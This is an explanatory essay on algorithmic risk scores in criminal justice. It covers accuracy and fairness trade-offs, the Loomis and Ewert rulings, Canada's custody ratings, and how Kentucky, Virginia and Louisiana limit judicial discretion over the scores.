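# Human oversight of algorithmic risk scores in criminal justice: who is responsible for what

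## Risk scores and the three levels of responsibility

A risk score is a number or label that estimates the likelihood of an event, such as a new offence or a missed court date, among people with similar recorded characteristics. A fixed formula or a trained model produces it, usually from a person's age, criminal record and a few other facts. Judges, police officers, probation officers and prison staff in many countries consult such scores when they decide whom to detain or release and how closely to supervise people. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of more than 200 such tools worldwide.

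The usual argument for the tools is that people judge risk inconsistently. Kent and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2025) of 31 direct comparisons as evidence that tools generally predict better than unstructured human judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review mostly American research in *Man and Machine* and find the comparison with judges more mixed, partly because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

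A risk score describes a group. If a man has a 20 per cent risk of reoffending, about one in five people with similar recorded characteristics reoffended, but the score does not show whether he will. The data also count only the reoffending that authorities recorded. The Brookings Institution's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* gives the example of marijuana. Estimates put use at roughly equal rates across racial groups in the United States, yet courts have convicted Black Americans of possession more often. A model trained on those convictions would rate Black Americans as riskier even without any difference in conduct.

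### Where scores enter a criminal case

*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) divides a criminal justice system into eight stages, from community policing to probation. The map covers only machine-learning tools, but simpler tools are also used across these stages. In police custody, a score can inform the choice between charging a suspect and offering an alternative such as a caution. Before trial, a score can inform a judge's decision on release. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, produces separate scores for a new conviction, a new violent conviction and a failure to appear, and a local framework turns them into a recommendation that the judge may disregard.

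At sentencing, a score may affect the choice between prison and a community sentence, the sentence's length, or conditions such as electronic tagging. Prison staff score people to plan treatment and prepare for release. In Catalonia, the law requires a risk assessment before anyone's definitive release, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). Parole boards and probation officers then use scores to set the terms and intensity of supervision.

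The same instrument is often used at several of these stages. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) covers studies in which officials completed the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a questionnaire, before sentence, before release from prison, or within 90 days of placement in the community. A high score can lead to imprisonment at one of these points and extra help at another.

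### Formulas, trained models and structured judgement

The simplest tools are points formulas. Jung and colleagues, whose work Brookings describes, proposed a pretrial release checklist with two factors: the defendant's age and number of past failures to appear. In the jurisdiction they studied, individual judges released from about 50 to almost 90 per cent of defendants. In a simulation, following the checklist reduced detentions by 30 per cent without increasing pretrial misconduct, though a simulation leaves out how real judges would respond to the checklist. The Public Safety Assessment is a longer points formula, with nine factors. Its weights appear to come from logistic regression (a standard method for relating several factors to a yes-or-no outcome), rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

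In machine learning, a computer fits many candidate rules to past cases and keeps whichever predicts with the least error. A random forest, for instance, combines the outputs of many decision trees that each sort people through a series of splits. This can capture combinations of factors that a sum of points would miss, but nobody can isolate how much weight one factor carried.

In structured professional judgement, an official rates a fixed list of factors and then personally makes the overall assessment. Police in England and Wales assess registered sex offenders this way with the Active Risk Management System. Officers consider six risk factors and five protective factors, then assign a high, medium or low priority for police work. Kent and colleagues note that two officers can both follow the framework and reach different ratings. The assessment also includes a points score from a separate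 tool, so in practice it combines professional judgement with numerical scoring.

Most tools in use are simple statistical formulas. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working application of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. That count is too low, because police in Durham, England, used a random forest called HART from 2018 to 2021, but they seem right that such applications are rare. The inputs are few and mostly plain facts, so there are few complex patterns for a model to detect, and the evidence that machine learning predicts reoffending better is mixed. It is also unclear whether some well-known tools use machine learning. Kent and colleagues describe COMPAS, a commercial American product, as machine learning, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reconstructions suggesting that it is close to a weighted sum. Its vendor has published too little to settle the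 matter. Whether a weighted sum legally counts as artificial intelligence is also disputed.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a tool scores 1,000 people, of whom 200 will reoffend. Someone has to choose between two possible cut-offs, the scores at which a person moves from one risk label to the next.

| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged as high risk | 300 | 450 |
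| Flagged, and reoffend | 120 | 150 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend (false positives) | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged, but reoffend (false negatives) | 80 | 50 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 40% | 33% |
| False positive rate, among the 800 who do not reoffend | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| False negative rate, among the 200 who do | 40% | 25% |

Lowering the cut-off correctly flags 30 more people who will reoffend and wrongly flags 120 more who will not, which is four extra false positives for each extra correct flag. Whether that is too many depends on what happens to the people flagged. Kent and colleagues suggest that many false positives may be acceptable where a flag brings extra safeguarding against domestic abuse, and unacceptable where it keeps a suspect in custody before trial. Resources matter too, because each false positive takes up specialist time that another case may need.

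That choice belongs to the policymaker, meaning the legislature, ministry, agency head or chief constable who decides whether to adopt a tool, which one, for what decision and with what legal weight. The developer has often set the cut-off already, and a policymaker who buys such a tool also accepts its four-to-one trade-off, knowingly or not.

The frontline official is the judge, probation officer, police officer or prison professional who produces, reads or acts on the score in a single case. This person sees one defendant and the label "high risk". Under the higher cut-off, 60 of every 100 people with that label will not reoffend, but the official can't tell this from the label. The official also can't tell how close the person was to the cut-off, although people who score 29 and 30 may not differ in any way that matters. Giving officials the probability would help, but Kent and colleagues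 warn that without training they may turn it back into a label, for example by treating anything above 0.7 as high.

The 180 and the 80 cannot be seen from a single case, so counting them requires an oversight body, meaning an organisation or committee that checks how a tool performs and how officials use it across many cases. This may be an inspectorate, auditor, regulator, ethics committee or, through the appeals that reach it, a higher court. Even then, the count is harder than the table suggests. A person in custody has little chance to reoffend in the community, so the records cannot show whether the flag was right. Extra supervision may also prevent the offence that the tool predicted, and the correct warning will then be recorded as a false positive.

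### What the accuracy figures mean

The share of correct predictions is a poor guide. In the invented example, the higher cut-off gives correct predictions for 740 of 1,000 people and the lower for 650, but a tool that flagged nobody would be correct for 800.

Researchers mostly report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues (2021) found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. For tools used at sentencing, Fazel and colleagues found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 participants. At 0.70, a tool gives the higher score to the person who did not reoffend in about three of every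 ten such pairs, so it is useful but far from able to reliably predict who will reoffend.

The AUC measures only ranking. It is the same whichever cut-off a policymaker picks, so it cannot show how many people a given cut-off will wrongly flag. It also does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted rates match observed ones. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 per cent of the people it gives a 20 per cent risk will reoffend. A tool could rank people well even if 30 or 70 per cent of its "50 per cent" group reoffended. Fazel and colleagues found calibration figures in only two of 36 studies, both of Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

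A tool that predicts well in one place may not do so in another, so it needs validation, a test of how well it predicts in the population on which officials use it. COMPAS, for example, was developed mainly on men, and Hamilton (2019) found that it overestimated women's risk. Who runs the test also matters. Fazel and colleagues found higher AUCs in small studies and in studies co-written by a tool's developers. They rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as at high risk of bias, but acknowledged that their rating scheme comes from medicine and may be too severe for research on crime.

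### Why fairness measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants far more often than white ones. The vendor replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

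Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, at least one of their error rates must differ. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

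The invented example can be extended by comparing the 1,000 people under the higher cut-off with a second group of 1,000, of whom 300 reoffend. If flags must be equally reliable in both groups (40 per cent of flagged people reoffend) and the tool must miss the same share of reoffenders (40 per cent), it has to catch 180 of the 300 reoffenders in the second group and flag 450 people in total. It would then wrongly flag 270 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 38.6 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent in the first group. If each flag added 100 days in custody, people who would not reoffend would serve an average of 38.6 extra days in the second group and 22.5 in the first.

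Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof covers risk estimates made by human judges as well as by formulas, so scrapping the tool would not remove the conflict.

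Kent and colleagues give calibration great weight because, if "high risk" meant one thing for women and another for men, each official would have to guess how to correct for it. But the 270 people in the second group who will commit no new offence have a competing claim, since members of their group are more likely to be wrongly flagged. More data cannot settle which claim should prevail. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats the choice of an accuracy measure as normative, along with the choice of outcome and the decision to predict at all. The choice of measure therefore belongs to policymakers, who can be held publicly accountable for it. A judge who adjusted for it privately would only add a rule that nobody else could see.

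### Two kinds of oversight

Laws and guidelines often call for "human oversight" without specifying who should provide it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for at least three layers: real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts a single output; systemic oversight, in which people watch performance over many cases and redesign or retrain the system; and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. For criminal justice, it is clearer to keep "human oversight" for the judgement of the frontline official who may accept or reject a score in an individual case, and to use "institutional oversight" for the checks that organisations make on the tool itself through approval, validation, monitoring and audit.

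Judges and auditors cannot replace each other. A judge can notice that a defendant has a job and a stable home that the formula ignored, but cannot notice that the tool overestimates risk for women in general. An auditor can detect that overestimate but cannot see what the formula missed about a particular defendant. Gaube and colleagues warn of designs that give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, as happens when the law expects a judge to catch a calibration error.

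Frontline officials can make two opposite mistakes with risk scores. One is to rely on them too much, which psychologists link to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence goes against it. Legal writers worry about this a good deal, but the evidence so far gives limited support for their concern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges over-rely on scores, and in one laboratory study participants changed their prediction after seeing the algorithm's in only 7 per cent of cases. However, the good studies cover few tools, nearly all in the United States, and provide little evidence about busy custody sergeants or prison psychologists.

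The opposite failure is overriding a score without justification. An override is a decision or rating that departs from the one the tool indicates, upward if stricter and downward if more lenient. Slobogin (2021) argues that officials should not adjust a well-validated score at all, since their intuitions often rest on factors that the tool has already counted. A study by Guay and Parent (2018) gives this some support: overrides appeared to make predictions worse overall, especially downward ones. Others answer that every tool leaves something out. Kent and colleagues give the example of a person whom a gang is actively targeting, and they would permit overrides in such cases, with written reasons. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because much of it is about whether the official has information that the formula omits. An official can judge that only if the tool's factors are open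 to inspection.

The Brookings Institution also recommends a detailed explanation for every departure from a score. This discourages arbitrary departures, but if agreeing with the score requires no explanation, it may also make agreement the easier choice. Even after a well-reasoned override, others may still use the original score. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* cites reports from Catalonia that prison staff lowered a high score and justified the change, but prosecutors then quoted the original score to oppose release.

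Four questions therefore apply to any tool in use. Who chose the tool, including the outcome it predicts, the cut-off and the balance of errors? Who could depart from the score in an individual case, and what consequences would they face for doing so? Who checked the tool's performance across cases, and were they independent of the people who built it? Who could stop its use? Kent and colleagues want oversight bodies to have the power to require retraining when a tool drifts, since a body without that power can only report the errors it finds. The literature divides these duties in more detail, but these four questions are enough to compare tools as different as a nine-factor checklist and a random forest.

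## Loomis and Ewert: what two supreme courts required

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that a judge had used a COMPAS score to sentence him. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a prisoner objected that the prison service used five assessment tools on Indigenous people without knowing whether the tools worked for that group. Neither man could prove that his scores were wrong. The Wisconsin court told sentencing judges to treat the score with caution, whereas the Canadian court held that the prison service had to research whether its tools worked for Indigenous people.

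### The score in Loomis's presentence report

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences and said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the other three charges but left them "read in", so the judge could still consider them.

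The judge then ordered a presentence report, which included a COMPAS assessment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. COMPAS uses the criminal file and an interview to produce three risk scores, shown as bars from one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also included the department's warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison.

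The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment. He added that a judge looking at the bar charts did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The sentencing judge refused the request and said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. The case reached the state supreme court as a question of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

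### The three due process claims

Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of his score because Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treats the formula's weights as a trade secret. The court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have disputed any wrong answers. One answer listed 12 earlier arrests. Loomis could have disputed that count, but if the formula gave 12 arrests too much weight, he had no way to see or contest that.

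The court also had little evidence with which to judge COMPAS's accuracy itself. A New York study had found the tool satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, and a 2010 study for the same department found that it met the conventional standard for predicting general reoffending but not violence. Nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin. ProPublica had published its analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, less than two months before the ruling. The court cited the analysis and noted that Northpointe disputed it, but did not try to resolve the dispute. It said in a footnote that it was in no position to evaluate the science. Expertise alone would not have settled the dispute, which was about which measure of fairness to use.

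Loomis's second claim was that a score built on group data denied him an individualised sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the outcome. It cited the Department of Corrections' example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures on supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expected its own staff to disagree with such tools in about 10 per cent of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

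His third claim concerned gender. Loomis said that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each person with others of the same gender. Neither side could show which was true because the formula was secret. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, but this was an assumption, since it had not seen the formula. It also held that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

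### What the court allowed and what it required

The court let judges keep using COMPAS, with limits. They may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

These limits are hard to apply. The court said judges may use a score in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, but it also held that a score may not determine whether an offender is incarcerated. A judge can perhaps satisfy both by treating a low score as one of several reasons for leniency. But a defendant with a high score then lacks a reason for leniency that others have, and he may see no difference between that and being punished for his score.

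Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now list the assessment's limits and give five written cautions. The court did not assign anyone the tasks in the right-hand column below, which follow from the nature of each problem.

| Caution to the judge | Who could act on the problem |
|---|---|
| The vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores | The vendor, or the department when it negotiates the contract |
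| Scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual | The judge, by looking at the defendant's circumstances |
| Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk | The department, by testing for it and choosing a fairness measure |
| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a Wisconsin validation, and tools need constant monitoring and updating | The department, by commissioning the study |
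| Its developers intended COMPAS for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | The judge, by limiting its use, or the policymaker, by choosing another tool |

Only the cautions about group data and intended use give the judge much to do. The others describe work that someone else has not done. The department had been using COMPAS statewide for about four years without a Wisconsin validation study. The court required the department to tell judges this but did not order it to do the study. The court also wrote that places using these tools must have the capacity to maintain and monitor them, but it set no deadline and named no one to check.

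### How much should a judge discount a score?

A judge who reads a caution learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. If the tool has not been validated in Wisconsin, the judge cannot tell whether an eight should count as a six or a nine. The caution about minority defendants is even harder to use, because the judge does not know whether to mark down every Black defendant's score, only the high ones, or none. If a high-risk label is equally reliable for Black and white defendants, as the vendor claimed, marking it down for one group would make it less reliable.

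The court argues that the judge never has to work out how much to discount the score, because the other evidence must be enough to support the sentence. This protects defendants from being imprisoned on the score alone, but it works best when the score adds nothing. When the other evidence is finely balanced, the score could decide the sentence, and the judge still doesn't know how far to trust it.

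Judges who use COMPAS also risk counting the same facts twice, because the score draws largely on criminal history, which they already consider. Loomis's judge said that the score "reinforced" what he had already concluded from the offence and from Loomis's history, but to a considerable extent the score reflected the same arrests.

Two members of the court wrote separately about these difficulties. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. The distinction makes sense in principle, but an appeal court can't easily tell from a transcript which the judge did. Loomis's judge named the score among his reasons for refusing probation. After the challenge, he said it had made no difference, and the supreme court accepted that he had given it "little or no weight". The judge had not seen the five cautions when he passed sentence, but the court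 held that this did not matter either, since the outcome would have been the same. Still, Loomis was a weak test case, because his own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson would also have required judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any tool they consider, which would at least give an appeal court something to review. She disclosed that her colleagues had refused Northpointe permission to file a brief about COMPAS, then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. A trial judge given a page of cautions is unlikely to understand the tool any better.

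The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds courts only in Wisconsin. Its limits on the use of risk scores resemble those the Indiana Supreme Court set in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), which the Wisconsin judges quoted. The Indiana court held that scores should not count as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or determine the length of a sentence, but could help a court decide how the person would serve it.

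### Ewert's five tools

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He had spent more than 30 years in federal custody when the Supreme Court of Canada decided his case. He challenged five tools that Correctional Service Canada, the federal prison service, used to assess prisoners:

- the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, designed to detect psychopathy but also used to assess the risk of reoffending
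- the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, which estimate the risk of violent reoffending
- Static-99, which estimates the risk of sexual and violent reoffending
- the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender, which assesses the risk of sexual reoffending in connection with treatment.

Researchers had developed and tested all five tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. The trial judge found that officials had considered results from some of the tools in decisions about Ewert's security level, parole and escorted absences from prison.

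Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. It closed his grievance in 2005, saying that it was reviewing its tools. Federal courts dismissed his case in 2007 and 2008, partly because the review was still under way. By the trial in 2015, there was no evidence that the service had finished the review.

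### A duty to find out

Canada's Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The government argued that this covered only record-keeping, such as writing down a test result correctly, and that "accurate" does not apply to statistical scores, which only predict more or less well. The majority in Ewert rejected both arguments and held that the service must take steps to ensure that it relies on scores that predict strongly rather than poorly. The government had also praised the tools as objective. The majority replied that if the tools are valuable because they can be scientifically validated, there is all the more reason to validate them.

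Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that cultural differences probably made the tools less valid for Indigenous people to some degree, but he could not say whether the effect was small and tolerable or large and intolerable. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools produced, or were likely to produce, false results. The Supreme Court required him to show instead that the service had failed to take reasonable steps. In practice, this meant showing that the service had some reason to doubt the tools and had done nothing about it.

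This seems the better rule, because under the Court of Appeal's test a prison service could protect a doubtful tool from challenge by never studying it. Matychuk, in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, describes Ewert's positive evidence as rather slim, but Ewert could hardly have produced more, since a prisoner cannot run a validation study himself.

The record against the service was strong. It had known of the concern since 2000, the research was feasible, and it had already tested some other tools on Indigenous prisoners and stopped using them. The majority also relied on the Act's principle that prison practices must respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. If the service wanted to keep the five tools, it had to at least research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might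 then have to drop them or change how it used them. The majority pointed out that a tool could also underestimate risk in one group, which would endanger the public.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed, largely because of the same lack of research that had won him his statutory claim. He argued that using unvalidated tools was arbitrary and so violated his rights to liberty and security. To prove this, he had to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting risk, but a tool with an unknown amount of bias may still have some predictive value. He also claimed unequal treatment, but the evidence showed only that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, not that they overestimated those prisoners' risk. The judges also declined to recognise a new constitutional principle that the state must obey the law, which his lawyers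 had not argued for in detail.

Ewert obtained only a declaration that the service had breached its duty. The declaration did not cancel any decision about him, and the Supreme Court did not restore the trial judge's order barring the use of the tools in his case. Two of the nine judges would have dismissed the appeal. They read the duty as one of accurate record-keeping and thought prisoners should challenge individual decisions through judicial review. Under their reading, each prisoner would have had to challenge the validity of the same tool in his own case.

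### Validation after Ewert

The declaration set no timetable. In recommendations for 2019–20 (republished by Indigenous Watchdog), Canada's Correctional Investigator, the ombudsman for federal prisoners, urged the service to respond publicly to the ruling and to have independent experts test every tool it used on Indigenous people.

Some research did follow. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a study by Lee, Hanson and Blais of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual crimes. Over ten years, Static-99R, a revised version of Static-99, had an AUC of 0.66 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for white men, and its predicted rates matched the Indigenous men's recorded reoffending well. A related tool, Static-2002R, had a lower AUC of 0.61 for Indigenous men and overestimated their reoffending, although only 101 of them were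 in that part of the analysis.

The researchers concluded that the evidence now justified using Static-99R for Indigenous men, but not Static-2002R. This is the kind of answer the Supreme Court had asked for, but it covers only one of Ewert's five tools. All the men in the study had been classified as high in risk or need, so the result may not apply to others. Hanson helped create Static-99, so independent researchers should repeat the study.

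### The Custody Rating Scale and its overrides

Ewert had not challenged the Custody Rating Scale, the tool that affects the most prisoners. The service applies this formula to everyone entering federal custody to help choose between minimum, medium and maximum security. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) found that the service had not validated the scale since 2012 and had never validated it for Black offenders specifically. The level matters for release because people who start in minimum security are more likely to get parole when they first become eligible.

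The auditors examined admissions from April 2018 to December 2021:

| Group | Admissions | Minimum | Medium | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 6,831 | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Indigenous men | 3,880 | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Black men | 1,134 | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| White women | 549 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Indigenous women | 462 | 26% | 66% | 8% |
| Black women | 50 | 74% | 26% | 0% |

These are the levels people received after staff accepted or overrode the scale's result. They aren't adjusted for differences in offence or record, so they cannot show by themselves how much of the gap is unjustified. Part of it may come from the formula, which gives extra weight to age at sentencing, age at first federal admission and number of earlier convictions. Youth is a strong predictor of misconduct in prison, and Indigenous and Black people are younger on average when they enter custody. Using age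 could therefore make the scale more accurate and also widen the gap.

Overrides widened the gap further for Indigenous prisoners. The auditors found that staff were more likely to raise Indigenous offenders above the scale's result than non-Indigenous offenders, and less likely to lower them to minimum security. Overrides are common. According to *Concordance Between the Custody Rating Scale (CRS) and Offender Security Level (OSL)*, the final level matched the scale's result for 74 per cent of newly admitted men and 69 per cent of men returned to custody after release.

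This complicates the case for human oversight as a remedy for a biased tool. The Canadian staff could depart from the score, and since 2019 the law had barred them from using an Indigenous person's social history, such as the effects of dispossession on a family, to raise the assessed risk. They still moved Indigenous prisoners upward more often. Some of those decisions may have been sound, and each may have looked reasonable in its own file. The pattern became visible only when auditors reviewed thousands of files.

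The auditors had no power to change what they found. They had reported problems with the security placement of Indigenous offenders in earlier audits, and Auditor General Karen Hogan said in a news release from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada that the service had "done little" since her office raised similar issues in 2015, 2016 and 2017. Her office recommended reviewing the scale with external experts and regularly monitoring how often staff override it and why. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts added some pressure by calling on the service to report back on changes to the scale and the reasons for overrides.

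Correctional Service Canada then tested the scale again. In *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023), McKendy, Woodard and Keown concluded that it still had predictive validity for Indigenous men. They found that men with higher ratings were more likely to be involved in incidents or disciplinary charges in prison, though the link was weaker for men returned to custody. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders* reports that the scale remained valid for Indigenous women too.

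These findings are useful but do not resolve much of the auditors' concern. A scale can rank Indigenous men correctly against one another and still place too many of them in maximum security. Closer surveillance at higher levels may also produce more recorded incidents, which would make the ratings look more accurate than they are. Both the Auditor General and the Correctional Investigator had asked for outside experts, but the studies came from the service's Research Branch, which Correctional Service Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* describes as an in-house unit. A valid scale also would not explain why staff more often override it to place Indigenous people at a higher security level. Correctional Service Canada's *Appearance before the Senate Standing Committee on National Security* (2025), its October 2025 briefing, still listed security classification and the overrepresentation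 of Indigenous and Black offenders among the service's "hot issues".

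## Kentucky, Virginia and Louisiana: how much discretion legislators leave

In Kentucky, Virginia and Louisiana, legislators decided much of how risk scores would be used. Kentucky's judges must consider a score before trial, Virginia's judges receive one as advice at sentencing, and Louisiana's parole board cannot release anyone who lacks a low-risk rating. By contrast, Wisconsin's Department of Corrections and Canada's prison service chose their own tools, and courts ruled on their use years later.

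| Rule | Decision | Effect of the score | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2011 | Release before trial | Low or moderate risk creates a presumption of release without payment | The judge |
| Kentucky, 2017 | Release before trial on low-level charges | Low or moderate risk leads to release without money bail | Nobody, if the defendant qualifies |
| Virginia, statewide from 2002 | Prison or an alternative for some nonviolent felonies | A low score leads to a recommendation against prison | The judge |
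| Louisiana, 2024 | Parole | A moderate or high score rules out parole | The board can refuse a low-risk prisoner but cannot parole the others |

### Kentucky's presumption of release

Kentucky's legislature passed a broad criminal justice reform in 2011, under pressure from rising prison costs. The reform's bail provision (section 431.066 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes) requires judges to consider a pretrial risk assessment. If a defendant poses a low risk, the judge must order release on a promise to return, or on a bond that the defendant pays only after missing court. Moderate-risk defendants get the same terms, but the judge must also consider conditions such as electronic monitoring or drug testing.

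The presumption is weaker than it sounds, because the judge still decides whether the defendant is likely to flee or endanger anyone, and the score is only part of the evidence. For drug charges that normally lead to probation, the reform also required judges who refused release to give their reasons in a written order.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the economist Megan Stevenson, examined more than a million Kentucky cases from before and after the law. Judges sharply changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Some of those who no longer had to pay would presumably have found the money anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial offending also rose. Over the following years, much of the change wore off as judges drifted back towards their earlier habits.

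The whole state adopted the law at once, as part of a larger package, so a before-and-after comparison cannot cleanly separate the effect of the score from that of the other changes. The drift back is still informative because the statute still required judges to consider the score. They could meet that duty by looking at the score and then doing what they had always done.

The evidence on race is less settled. *Assessing the Assessments* (Bavitz, Bookman and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier draft of Stevenson's study, in which Black and white defendants in the same county benefited about equally. Across the state, however, that draft found that release rose more for white defendants, because judges in counties with mostly white defendants relaxed bail more. In the published version, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different regional trends.

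Alex Albright, also an economist, compared defendants with the same risk label in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). Among people rated moderate risk, judges set aside the presumption more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. As with the Canadian security ratings, each decision might look sensible when reviewed alone. An unbiased formula would not have prevented this disparity, because it arose in how judges responded to the scores.

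Bavitz and colleagues credit Kentucky's Pretrial Services Office with collecting data on the reform and adapting to what it found. At the start of 2017 the state went further and required release without money bail for everyone charged with a low-level crime and rated low or moderate risk. This made the score binding on judges, but only in favour of release, and might reduce the differences between counties.

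### Virginia's advice at sentencing

When Virginia's legislature abolished parole in the 1990s, it told a new sentencing commission to develop a risk tool and to study whether a quarter of the nonviolent felons bound for prison or jail could safely receive another sanction. That amounts to setting the cut-off by how many people the state wants to divert, before asking how much risk this involves. The tool went into use statewide in 2002 for drug, fraud and theft offences. Among people whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to prison or jail, it recommends an alternative for those with low enough scores.

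Virginia judges can ignore the tool's recommendation, and they need not explain why if their sentence falls within the guideline range. State law requires a written explanation for any sentence outside that range, but the state treats an ordinary prison term within it as compliant even if the tool recommended an alternative.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac evaluated the system in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges responded to the score by giving shorter sentences to people with low scores, as the legislature had hoped, but longer sentences to people with high scores, although the tool was meant to keep people out of prison. The two effects roughly offset each other. Stevenson and Doleac found no overall fall in incarceration and no robust evidence of less reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

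Age is part of the explanation. Youth was one of the factors that raised the score most, because young people reoffend more. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. After the tool was introduced, they still often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores implied.

These departures are not necessarily mistakes, because judges sentence for blame and deterrence as well as to prevent reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list both among the considerations that separate a decision from a prediction. A judge can accept that a young man is high risk and still think prison is wrong for him. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated full compliance with the tool, and young defendants fared worse than they did before real judges. They assumed that judges would give up their leniency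 towards the young, which the legislature had never asked them to do.

Racial disparities grew in the courts that seemed to use the score most. Those courts may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this does not prove that the score was the cause, but it gives some reason to doubt that following the score more closely would have made outcomes fairer by race.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Kentucky and Virginia fit this pattern. Stronger evidence on pretrial scores comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

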